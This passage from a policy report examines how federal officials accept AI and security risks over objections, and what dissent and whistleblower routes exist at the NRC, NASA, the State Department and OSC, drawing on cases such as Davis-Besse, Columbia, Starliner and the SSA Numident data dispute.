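Most safety rules for military AI are of that kind. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, and so are the responsible AI tenets, six principles for military AI set out in a 2021 Pentagon memorandum. Congress has required agencies to secure their information systems but left much of the detail of testing and authorization to officials. Some of those requirements are surely redundant, as when one military service repeats security checks that another has just completed. A team that removed only these would save time with little loss of safety.

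It is hard for an objector to find out what the team has waived. The notification law would still require notice to Congress if the team waived part of Directive 3000.09, a decision the directive leaves to the Deputy Secretary. The law would not apply to waiving a red-teaming requirement for a chatbot.

Hegseth has since gone further in one area outside AI, the use of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 5 memo that requires officials who ask to use these weapons to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force.

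There is a fair argument for recording refusals, since a drone attack on an undefended base is also a harm, and the person who delayed the defenses would otherwise not have to account for it. But the new rule does not require the same record for approvals. If the Pentagon applied it to AI, a tester who held up a model for two weeks would appear in a report, while an official who approved the model over the tester's objection might not. A more balanced rule would require a written reason in both cases.

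### What a signed acceptance is worth

Classified systems still need a security authorization, so a signed acceptance of security risk should exist for Grok even though OMB's AI rules do not apply. Under NIST's guidance, the authorizing official receives the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a list of unfixed weaknesses with dates for fixing them. In the decision, the official sets any conditions, an expiry date or renewal schedule, and sometimes the events that would reopen the decision.

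Conditions are especially useful to an objector. Suppose the authorizing official lets the benefits chatbot operate for a year if the vendor fixes a login weakness within 60 days. If the weakness is still there on day 61, the security staff can show that the system is operating outside the terms the official signed, and they no longer have to argue that she misjudged the risk.

| Document | Who signs | Who must learn of it | Must the agency publish it? |
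|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | An agency official | Chief AI Officer; OMB if it asks | A summary |
| Waiver of a minimum practice | Chief AI Officer | OMB, within 30 days | A summary |
| AI risk acceptance | Official accepting the risk | Nobody outside the agency | No |
| Security authorization | Authorizing official | System owner | No |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Congressional defense committees, within 30 days | No |

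A signed acceptance records who decided and when. It can also show an investigator what the official knew. For high-impact AI, she should have had the independent reviewer's comments when she signed, so she would struggle to claim later that nobody had warned her.

The same signature can protect the official, because she had the authority to accept the risk and used it as the rules provide. An investigator who finds only that she knew of a danger and signed anyway has shown that she overruled an objection, but not necessarily that she committed misconduct. A finding of misconduct would need something more, such as a false description of the risk, a breach of the conditions attached to the approval, or a violation of law.

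An investigator can check written reasons against the evidence. OMB requires reasons for a waiver but only a signature for a risk acceptance. Some officials give reasons anyway. In 2025, one at the Social Security Administration wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk. An investigator can ask what the need was, who had measured the risk, and whether anyone had told the official that the comparison was wrong.

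## Formal dissent procedures at the nuclear regulator, NASA and the State Department

OMB lets an official accept a risk without answering the people who warned about it, but a few agencies require an answer. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a decision can have a panel of colleagues examine it. A NASA engineer can take a disagreement up the chain of command as far as the head of the agency. Diplomats can write to the State Department's leadership and expect a reply.

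These procedures predate government chatbots by decades, so they have a track record. *Stifling Dissent*, a review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found few public cases where a dissent channel led to change or serious reconsideration of a policy. Some successes probably stay private, since a manager who quietly fixes a problem has no reason to announce it.

### How the NRC handles disagreement

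The NRC has one procedure for drafts and another for decisions.

An NRC employee who helps write or review a draft can refuse to endorse it, which the agency calls *non-concurrence*. The employee explains the objection on Form 757 and can ask for a response. According to NRC guidance, the objection then stays attached to the draft as it moves up to the managers who must approve it. For example, staff told the commissioners in a paper seeking approval for changes to reactor inspections that they had considered a non-concurrence about how to screen inspection findings.

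Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a *differing professional opinion*. The directive from NRC (2023) sets out these steps, each with a target in business days:

1. **Screening (10 days).** The employee describes the agency's position on Form 680, explains what is wrong with it and proposes an alternative. A program manager rejects filings that repeat an old issue without significant new information.
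2. **Informal settlement (10 days).** The program manager tries to get the employee and the responsible official to agree.
3. **Choosing a panel (10 days).** The panel normally has three members, one of them from a list of names the employee suggested. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and cannot be the employee's boss or boss's boss.
4. **Panel report (75 days).** The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the issues, examines records, interviews people and makes recommendations.
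5. **Decision (30 days).** A senior official rules on the objection and explains the ruling in writing.

The total is 135 business days, or 27 weeks. An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal on Form 690, but contractors cannot appeal. The target for deciding an appeal is another 77 business days.

The panel is more independent than the decision-maker, who is normally the director of the office that produced the disputed document. The panel's recommendations are not binding, so an office director could reject a challenge to her own office's work even if all three panel members supported it. She would have to explain why in writing, and the employee could appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's top staff official. Appeals from a few offices go to the commissioners instead.

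Filing an opinion does not suspend the decision, and the employee must still do any work that follows from the decision. Under the directive, senior officials are to act "as appropriate" if a filing appears to identify an immediate danger to the public, so an urgent case can move faster.

### The 2026 timetable

A slow review can become useless, as a dispute at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona illustrates. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test, and the plant's license allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with only one. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how the owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and how NRC staff filed differing professional opinions after the agency agreed. On a 27-week timetable, the 62 days would end long before anyone ruled on the objection.

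The NRC shortened its timetable for handling staff dissent in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports a target of 11 to 21 business days for a differing professional opinion, depending on its importance to safety. The target for a non-concurrence, which used to take 59 business days, is 11 to 15. Staff first rank each issue by safety significance and check whether the agency has already dealt with it. Employees assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish.

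Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that past reviews had been slow and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". An internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), had already confirmed complaints about delay, and senior managers wanted to match the effort spent on each case to its importance. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), based on talks with former commissioners and staff, made a similar case.

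At Palo Verde, a ruling within 21 business days would have come while the reactor was still running on one generator. But the whole review must now take less time than officials previously had just to read the panel's report and decide. The NRC tested the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Those trials are weak evidence that a panel can investigate a complex reactor problem in a month. King has promised that reviews will be just as thorough, but this has not yet been shown.

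The people who hear appeals may also have become less independent. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required White House review of all the agency's draft rules. A dissenter who objects to a White House priority now has less reason to expect the commissioners to side with her.

Dissent records can still be useful to people outside the agency. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its current overhaul of 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, along with management's responses. Because staff file objections on standard forms, Murray and Kaptur could ask for all of them without knowing who had objected or to what.

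### Results and reprisals at the NRC

Employees rarely use either procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and said the agency had decided 24 of them. An NRC *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* shows 11 filings in 2017 but only one in 2015. Non-concurrences are more common, at 12 to 22 a year from 2014 to 2017.

The NRC does not seem to publish how many of these objections changed a decision. The nearest substitute is a survey of 12 employees who had filed differing professional opinions. Nine responded, and seven of those nine said the process had added value to the final decision. This is a good result, but the survey left out anyone who had quit. Harrison found that managers would keep both procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal hearing.

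How dissenters fared afterwards is less clear. All nine survey respondents said that management had heard their views, and six had received an award. But the NRC's internal study of reprisals, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), appears to describe the same survey. It adds that some respondents believed they had been reassigned, excluded from work or marked down in their evaluations, though the NRC redacted the numbers.

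In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018), then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, published a leaked page with the numbers restored. Everyone who answered a follow-up survey in 2016 reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledged that only one person might have answered.

In a 2015 survey, 77 percent of Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45 percent in 1998. About 62 percent were willing to use the formal dissent procedures, while around 15 percent were not, most of whom feared the consequences. About a third of all employees thought using the procedures damaged careers.

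The NRC's inspector general investigated specific complaints in 2010 and confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings right after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filings had caused the lower ratings. Reprisal is often hard to prove because a manager can nearly always find another reason for a mediocre rating. Congress later required the NRC to report on what it had done about the reprisal study, according to a subsequent NRC report.

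### Davis-Besse

The best-known overruled objection at the NRC concerned Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, inspectors at other plants found cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, which meant shutting down. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for the spring.

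NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31. Managers never issued it and instead accepted a compromise that let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

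The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had delayed closing the plant largely to limit FirstEnergy's costs. The inspector general also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before closing the plant, although its own standard was reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, disputed the report and defended the decision as a legitimate safety judgment. GAO's 2004 review faulted the analysis, finding that the NRC had underestimated the risk and had mostly failed to document how it applied its own guidance.

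The case is better evidence of a bad decision process than of staff foresight. The staff were right to want an early inspection, but they were worried about cracks, and nobody had predicted a hole in the lid. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC inaccurate information about the reactor's condition. The lining held, so the extra weeks of operation did not harm the public.

Today's procedures probably would not have helped much. Non-concurrence, introduced in 2006, would have let staff attach an objection to the compromise but not block it. A differing professional opinion filed in early December 2001 would have taken until June on the 135-day timetable, three months after workers found the hole. On the 2026 timetable, a ruling could have come in early January, while the plant was still running.

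### Columbia

NASA's procedure grew out of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. During the shuttle's launch in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked several times for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing, but managers turned them down. The foam had made a hole in the wing, and on February 1 the shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

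The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The NRC's inspector general had made almost the same criticism about Davis-Besse eight months earlier. In both cases the objectors needed an inspection to prove their point, and managers had refused one.

The *Columbia* case only partly involved an overruled objection. Rodney Rocha, an engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal to obtain photographs "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it to the managers responsible. Some of them did not know who wanted the photographs or why. A better dissent procedure might have helped more than at Davis-Besse, where officials understood the staff's position. The accident investigation board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had discovered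 the damage early in the flight.

### NASA's technical authorities and formal dissent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace the current system to that recommendation, and NASA (2013) says the protection of dissenting opinions also originated in the board's report.

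At NASA, a *technical authority* is an engineer, safety specialist or medical officer who oversees a project without reporting to its manager. The manager is responsible for cost and schedule, while the technical authority is responsible for technical standards and is funded from outside the project. If a safety risk remains before a flight, the technical authority must agree that it is acceptable, the people who will bear it must consent, and the manager must formally accept it.

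OMB's AI rules require only the formal acceptance. Nobody asks applicants whether they consent to the risks of a benefits chatbot.

At NASA, *formal dissent* is for disagreements that the technical authority and the project cannot settle. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (NASA 2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision that an individual judges to be against NASA's interests and important enough for higher-level management to review. An earlier guide, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, adds that the individual must specifically ask for the procedure and that merely preferring another option is not enough. That guide uses the procedure's old name, which NASA changed in 2020 (NASA 2023).

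At NASA, the two sides first write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their different positions and what each recommends, then take it to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can go up another level, and eventually to the administrator, who runs the agency. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* note that even if writing the joint document doesn't resolve the dispute, it makes the decision at the next level more efficient. The process has no fixed time limit. This makes sense for an agency whose disputes may concern a launch next year or a spacecraft already in orbit, but it means dissenters can't hold managers to a deadline.

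NASA's dissent process also covers more than safety. A document quoted in the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) says a dissent should be "for the good of NASA", which includes safety, mission success and the individual project.

Safety officials can still be overruled under this procedure. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned a part of the fuel tank that might shed foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but did not try to stop the flight, because the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

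*Discovery* returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin judged the odds correctly, since a launch with a 2 percent chance of disaster will usually go well. The decision was still handled far better than the one on *Columbia*, because Griffin had heard the objections directly from the most senior engineer and safety official, he gave his reasons in public, and the crew had a fallback.

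### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first flight with a crew. Helium leaked from the capsule, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. Boeing argued that its tests showed the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. Some NASA engineers were not convinced, and the argument continued for most of the summer.

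On August 24, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It landed without serious trouble in September. Wilmore and Williams had expected to be away for about eight days but came home in March 2025 in a SpaceX capsule.

Starliner is probably the clearest modern case in which NASA acted on technical doubts despite a contractor's confidence and considerable pressure to finish a mission as planned. The capsule's safe landing doesn't show that the doubters were wrong, just as *Discovery*'s return doesn't prove Griffin right. NASA could also bring the astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. An agency without such an alternative might have weighed the same evidence differently.

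NASA released its investigation report in February 2026. The agency classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, said that failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the faulty hardware, and that disagreements over how to return the crew had descended into unprofessional conduct. The dissenters got the outcome they wanted in August, but they had to work in a hostile atmosphere even though the formal dissent procedure had existed for almost 20 years.

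### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. An employee who disagrees with a substantive foreign policy can use it to send a message to the department's leadership. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state, manages the channel. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, that office should acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The manual forbids reprisals against people who use the channel properly.

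The State Department's Policy Planning Staff can answer a dissent message by saying that the secretary has considered the objection and will keep the policy. No panel reviews the dissent, and there is no appeal. There seem to be no regular public figures on how many messages arrive, how often replies are late, or how many policies change as a result.

In April 1971, Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka (now the capital of Bangladesh), sent a cable in which 20 American officials protested their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killing of civilians. It is often counted as the first dissent cable. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, did not change course, because they needed Pakistan's help in opening relations with China. They had Blood removed from his post. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' professional body, gave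 him an award for dissent that year.

In 2017, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent against President Trump's order barring travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said that they should "either get with the program or they can go". The department's rule against reprisals was still in force, but his remark could easily discourage others from signing future dissents. Courts blocked the order within days in response to lawsuits, and the administration rewrote it, so the dissent deserves little credit for the change.

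Twenty-three employees at the US embassy in Kabul warned in a cable on July 13, 2021, that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that the Afghan government could collapse. They urged the State Department to begin evacuation flights by August 1 and to speed up the registration of Afghans who had worked for the United States. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read the cable and that some of its proposals were already under way. The White House announced flights for Afghan allies on July 14, probably too soon for the cable to have been the cause. The Taliban took Kabul on August 15.

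The procedure promises only a quick reply from the right people, and the Kabul cable got one. The cable may have added some urgency, but it clearly did not lead to an evacuation on the scale wanted by the diplomats who sent it.

The cable mattered more afterwards, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed it in 2023 while investigating the withdrawal. The department resisted, arguing that employees would be less candid if they expected Congress to read their messages. It let members see a redacted copy only after the committee threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. The NRC deals with this problem by letting the employee say whether the agency should consider releasing the file. That seems a better arrangement, although the agency still makes the final decision and may have to release records under freedom of information law.

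In February 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on foreign relations that makes failure to carry out the president's policy faithfully a ground for dismissal. The order did not abolish the Dissent Channel, and a diplomat can object to a policy while still carrying it out, but a cautious employee might wonder whether a supervisor will respect that distinction.

| | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent | State Dissent Channel |
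|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the objection | A panel, normally of three | Managers at the next level up | Policy Planning Staff |
| Who decides | Usually the head of the office responsible | Each higher level in turn | Nobody has to make a new decision |
| Time limit | Target of 11 to 21 business days | None fixed | Reply normally in 30 to 60 working days |
| Appeal | Executive director or commissioners | Up to the administrator | None |
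| Does filing halt the action? | No | No, but safety risks need the technical authority's agreement | No |

### Technical and policy objections

There is a reason to give a nuclear engineer a panel and a diplomat a letter, though the difference may seem unfair. A panel can check whether a generator would work in an emergency, and its members should reach roughly the same answer whatever their politics. Experts could not have settled for Nixon whether relations with China were worth staying silent about massacres in Bangladesh. A president answers to voters for choices like that, and a procedure that let three diplomats reverse him would be hard to defend in a democracy.

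Many disputes involve both a technical question and a policy question. At Davis-Besse, the technical question was how likely a nozzle was to fail, and the policy question was how much risk to accept to spare FirstEnergy a costly shutdown. The NRC's managers arguably did the most damage by mixing the two. If they had accepted the staff's view of the risk and openly said that the cost of a shutdown mattered more, Congress and the public could have judged that choice.

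The dispute over Grok also involves both technical and policy questions. Specialists can test whether Grok is easier to poison than other models. Hegseth's view that delay is more dangerous than imperfect alignment is largely a policy judgment, which a technical panel could not overrule. But a panel could have established how much worse Grok was than the alternatives. Anyone defending the approval on grounds of speed would then have had to say how much extra risk was worth taking.

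In 2025, a group of NASA staff cited the formal dissent policy in a letter to the interim administrator objecting to cuts and other changes across the agency. It made sense to write to him because he was the last step in the dissent process. But no technical authority can settle how large NASA's budget should be, so the letter was more like a policy objection sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel.

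### Is there an equivalent for AI?

No federal agency appears to have published a comparable procedure specifically for AI. The closest equivalent in OMB's rules is the independent reviewer of an impact assessment, who has no right to a reply or an appeal. No one was required to convene a panel on Matthew Johnson's memos about Grok.

Some employees could use an existing procedure to object to an AI system. The NRC accepts differing professional opinions about administrative and support matters related to its mission, so an engineer there could probably challenge a chatbot that summarizes license applications. NASA's definition of formal dissent is broad enough to cover an AI system that helps plan a mission. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency also handles differing professional opinions. But the State Department's Dissent Channel is for foreign policy, so a diplomat who thought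 the department's translation software was unreliable would probably have to complain elsewhere.

The Food and Drug Administration has a rule that other agencies could easily copy. According to Harrison's comparison of dissent programs, an official in its drug center who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. If the head of the benefits program had to write such a memo, she could still launch the chatbot with 52 wrong answers out of 400, but she would have to address the testers' recommendation directly. She might write that caseworkers make even more mistakes, which would be a good reason if true, and the testers could check it.

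A full NRC-style review would give the testers more, including a say in who sits on the panel and a right of appeal, but the main problem would be the time it takes. If the chatbot answered 1,000 questions each working day and got 13 percent of them wrong, it would give 2,730 wrong answers during a 21-day review and 17,550 during a 135-day review. NASA's arrangement would suit the testers better, because an independent specialist would have to agree to the remaining risk before any applicant used the chatbot.

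## Whistleblower disclosures that oblige someone to investigate

The chatbot's testers have no dissent procedure that fits their case, but they can use whistleblower law. A civil servant who reports certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) can trigger an investigation whose report the agency head must sign.

Protection from retaliation and the duty to investigate depend on different legal tests. The law forbids retaliation for a *protected disclosure*, which requires only that the employee reasonably believe what she reports. An agency has to investigate only if OSC finds a "substantial likelihood" that the report reveals wrongdoing or danger. The testers could therefore be protected from retaliation and still fail to get anyone to investigate the chatbot.

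### How OSC orders an investigation

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices* protects employees who report that officials broke a law or rule, abused their authority, wasted a large amount of money or were guilty of gross mismanagement. It also protects those who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A complaint about a lawful policy decision is protected only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals one of these problems. Telling a supervisor can be a protected disclosure, but this law does not require the supervisor to investigate.

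A disclosure to OSC can create that duty. Under the U.S. Code's *Provisions relating to disclosures of violations of law* (2023), OSC has 45 days to decide whether the disclosure meets the "substantial likelihood" standard. If it does, the special counsel, who runs OSC, sends it to the head of the agency. The agency head must investigate and send back a signed report within 60 days, unless OSC agrees to an extension. The report must describe the evidence, any violations and what the agency plans to do. The employee then has 15 days to comment, and the special counsel sends everything to the president and the relevant congressional committees.

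The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) has no authority to investigate the disclosure and does not choose who in the agency will, according to its *What Happens When an Employee Files a Disclosure Claim?* A referral about the Pentagon's use of Grok would go to Hegseth, whose own strategy called for deploying new models within 30 days. The special counsel can criticize a weak report or ask for a better one. If an agency head never replies, the special counsel must tell the president and Congress, but the statute sets no penalty.

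OSC also cannot halt the system. Its 45 days and the agency's 60 total 105 calendar days, or about 75 working days. At 1,000 questions a day and the same error rate, the chatbot would give 9,750 wrong answers in that time.

OSC's annual reports for the late 2010s show that it received roughly 1,500 to 2,000 disclosures a year and referred fewer than one in ten for investigation. Agencies confirmed most of the referred disclosures at least in part. This is a good record, especially since the agencies were investigating themselves, but OSC had already screened out the weaker cases. The figures also don't show how often an agency stopped what the employee had objected to.

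### Does a failed safety test qualify?

If an employee tells OSC only that "we deployed a model that failed its safety tests", that probably would not be enough, because it doesn't identify who might be hurt, how, or when.

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job in 2004 after telling a reporter and a congressional aide that her force was too small. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit listed three factors for judging a reported danger: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and how serious it would be. The court quoted a Senate report that made a similar distinction: a nuclear engineer's warning about an inadequate reactor cooling system would be protected, but an employee's general complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency does too little would not.

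When the case returned to the Federal Circuit, the court held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that one of Chambers's statements to a reporter was protected. She had said that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. Her disclosure of a budget request was not protected. The court added that disclosing a danger can be protected even if the danger results from a policy decision.

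Vaughn Standley, an Energy Department engineer, had less success when he objected to his supervisor's considering cutting the funds for a satellite sensor that detects nuclear explosions. In *Standley v. MSPB* (2017), a nonprecedential decision, the Federal Circuit treated his objection as a policy dispute. Failing to detect a nuclear explosion could be disastrous, but Standley had not shown how likely such a failure was or how much harm would follow.

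The chatbot's testers could make a stronger case than Standley on likelihood and timing, because they have measured an error rate of 13 percent and the errors would begin on the first day. Their case is weaker on the kind of harm, since a wrong answer about a disability payment usually costs someone money. The warnings about Grok involve a more serious harm, because a poisoned intelligence report could get people killed, but an employee would need evidence of how likely that is on the systems the military actually uses.

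Additional facts could change the answer for the chatbot:

| What the employee can show | Would it probably qualify? |
|---|---|
| The model failed its safety tests | No, this is too vague |
| It got 52 of 400 questions wrong, and an official accepted the risk | Doubtful, since she had the authority to accept it and the harm is mostly financial |
| The agency skipped an impact assessment that OMB required | Better, as a possible violation of a rule |
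| A manager deleted the failed tests before the official signed | Yes, if the deletion hid a danger or broke a rule |
| Wrong answers led patients to miss dialysis | Yes, as a specific danger that has already caused harm |

The third row depends on whether an OMB memorandum counts as a "rule", which an agency might dispute. The fourth row is stronger because deleting results deceives the official who has to accept the risk. OSC also accepts disclosures about censorship of research, analysis or technical information.

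Gross mismanagement is a harder ground to use. The employee must show that reasonable people could not debate the error, and an official with a large backlog can nearly always argue that delay would have been worse.

An employee whose principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing has to prove that the agency acted in reprisal for a disclosure she made in the normal course of that work. A software tester probably does not have that kind of job, but an agency could argue that someone on a compliance or red team does.

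Employees can disclose classified information to fewer recipients. A civilian at the Pentagon can take it to OSC or an inspector general, but can take it to Congress only if a non-intelligence agency classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. This law does not cover the NSA, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies, so the NSA staff who reviewed Grok would need a different route.

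### Urgent concerns in the intelligence agencies

Intelligence staff can report an *urgent concern*, which includes a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity but not a difference of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the Director of National Intelligence has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Staff at the NSA and other Pentagon agencies can use a parallel route through their own inspectors general.

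These are the shortest deadlines of any route to Congress, but one was missed in their first famous test. On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president by phone to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent on August 26. Joseph Maguire, the acting director, did not forward it within seven days. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

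Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed. Congress received it on September 25, after the House had opened an impeachment inquiry. Maguire sent it about three weeks late, and only under heavy political pressure. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

In 2022, Congress widened the legal definition of an urgent concern and gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what qualifies. This ruled out the Justice Department's argument, but another complaint still took far longer to arrive.

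In May 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The Wall Street Journal revealed in February 2026 that the complaint had stalled inside her agency. It reportedly alleged that Gabbard had restricted the distribution of an intelligence report for political reasons, which she denied. The inspector general's office had found one allegation not credible and could not reach a conclusion on another.

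The seven-day deadline did not apply without a finding that the complaint was credible. The employee could still approach Congress directly, but first needed instructions on how to do so securely from the director, Gabbard, who was the subject of the allegations. Gabbard said that she did not learn until December that she had to provide those instructions. A small group of congressional leaders saw a redacted copy of the complaint in early February, about nine months after the employee had filed it.

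An NSA tester who found that Grok was corrupting intelligence reports could reasonably claim to be reporting an urgent concern. That claim would be weaker for a complaint that Grok writes poor logistics forecasts, because forecasting an army's supplies is not obviously an intelligence activity.

### Military personnel and contractors

A separate statute protects members of the armed forces who report dangers to Congress, an inspector general or their commanders. If a service member alleges reprisal, the inspector general must also investigate the original problem, unless somebody has already done so adequately. A soldier punished for reporting a faulty targeting tool can therefore trigger a review of the tool by alleging reprisal. Hegseth has ordered changes to how the Pentagon's inspectors general handle complaints.

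Federal law protects employees of most federal contractors from retaliation if they report a danger connected with their contract to the officials overseeing it, an inspector general or a member of Congress. An xAI engineer who told GSA about a safety flaw in Grok, the product the company was selling, could plausibly qualify. But the inspector general's duty under that law is to investigate any retaliation, which may not include testing Grok.

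Contractor employees at Energy Department sites may also refuse to take part in work that they reasonably fear will cause serious injury (Department of Energy case decision, 2025). They must first ask the contractor to fix the problem. This right could matter at the national laboratories, where contractors employ most of the staff.

### Charles Borges and the Social Security data

The best-documented recent case concerns a database rather than an AI model, but it includes a signed risk acceptance much like the ones agencies use for AI. Charles Borges, a Navy veteran, became chief data officer of the Social Security Administration (SSA) in January 2025. That winter, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, sought access to the agency's records. A federal court restricted their access in March, but the Supreme Court lifted the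 restrictions on June 6.

Four days later, John Solly, a DOGE member working at SSA, asked for a cloud environment that could hold a copy of Numident. This database contains the information people give when applying for a Social Security card, including birth dates, addresses and parents' names. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), written by Borges's lawyers, describes what followed.

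On June 12, a career official sent Aram Moghaddassi, who became SSA's chief information officer that month, a form for accepting the risk. The assessment rated the risk very high and warned that unauthorized access to Numident would have a "catastrophic impact". DOGE's developers would control the environment instead of the division that normally managed it, and they could open parts of it to the public. The assessment recommended that the developers avoid using real data, work with the usual division and obtain a security authorization.

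Staff gave DOGE control of the environment on June 23 and 24 but held back the data until someone could explain how SSA would monitor it. On June 25, they asked Michael Russo, a senior official aligned with DOGE, to authorize the transfer, and he replied, "Approved". Moghaddassi, who wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and added, "I accept all risks", signed a provisional authorization on July 15.

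The June assessment makes this a clear case of an overruled objection. Roles may also have been poorly separated. An SSA employee told Borges that Moghaddassi owned two self-administered cloud accounts, and NIST bars an authorizing official from owning the system he authorizes. However, owning the accounts may not have made him the system's owner in NIST's sense.

Borges raised his concerns with his superiors on August 6, 2025, and over the next five days he asked other officials for information. Some staff sent him documents, including the approvals by Russo and Moghaddassi. Solly and two colleagues did not answer. Borges also learned that SSA's lawyers had advised employees not to respond to him.

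On August 26, his lawyers sent the disclosure to OSC and four congressional committees, alleging violations of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and a danger to the public. SSA replied that it stored the data in a long-standing environment that had robust safeguards and was walled off from the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Whistleblower says DOGE copied Social Security data to insecure cloud environment* (2025).

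SSA's answer did not fully meet the objection. A system closed to outsiders can still lack independent oversight of insiders, and the June assessment had warned that those insiders could open it up. But Borges had not shown that anyone had stolen or misused the copy. He had limited access to the environment and relied partly on colleagues' reports. His claim that officials broke security rules was therefore stronger than any claim that harm was likely soon.

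Borges resigned within days. AP reported his complaint that SSA's actions since the disclosure had made his duties "impossible to perform legally and ethically".

If OSC and SSA had each used the full time allowed, SSA's report would have been due around December 9, 2025. There seems to be no public record of whether OSC ordered one. In November, three senators asked SSA's inspector general to review the disclosures, and Gillibrand, Schumer and Alsobrooks (2026) repeated the request in February.

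They gained new grounds for asking in January 2026, when the government told a court that DOGE staff at SSA had shared agency data through Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved for storing it. SSA could not determine exactly what the staff had shared or whether the data were still on Cloudflare. MarketWatch wrote that this mirrored Borges's disclosure. The filing makes his general warning about weak controls more credible, but it did not confirm that anyone had exposed the Numident copy, because Cloudflare was not the cloud environment he had described.

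A second, anonymous whistleblower then alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told coworkers he had two databases, Numident and a database of deaths, with at least one on a thumb drive. The Washington Post (2026) reported that SSA's inspector general had shared this complaint with GAO, which was already auditing DOGE's access to data. SSA disputed the claims, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). The inspector general's office told lawmakers on March 6 that releasing more about the complaint could jeopardize any investigation.

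In November 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight sued SSA for emails and other records about the data. SSA had not produced any, even those the group requested in October 2025, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026). Fifteen months after Borges's disclosure, no investigator appears to have published a finding on whether the cloud copy was safe.

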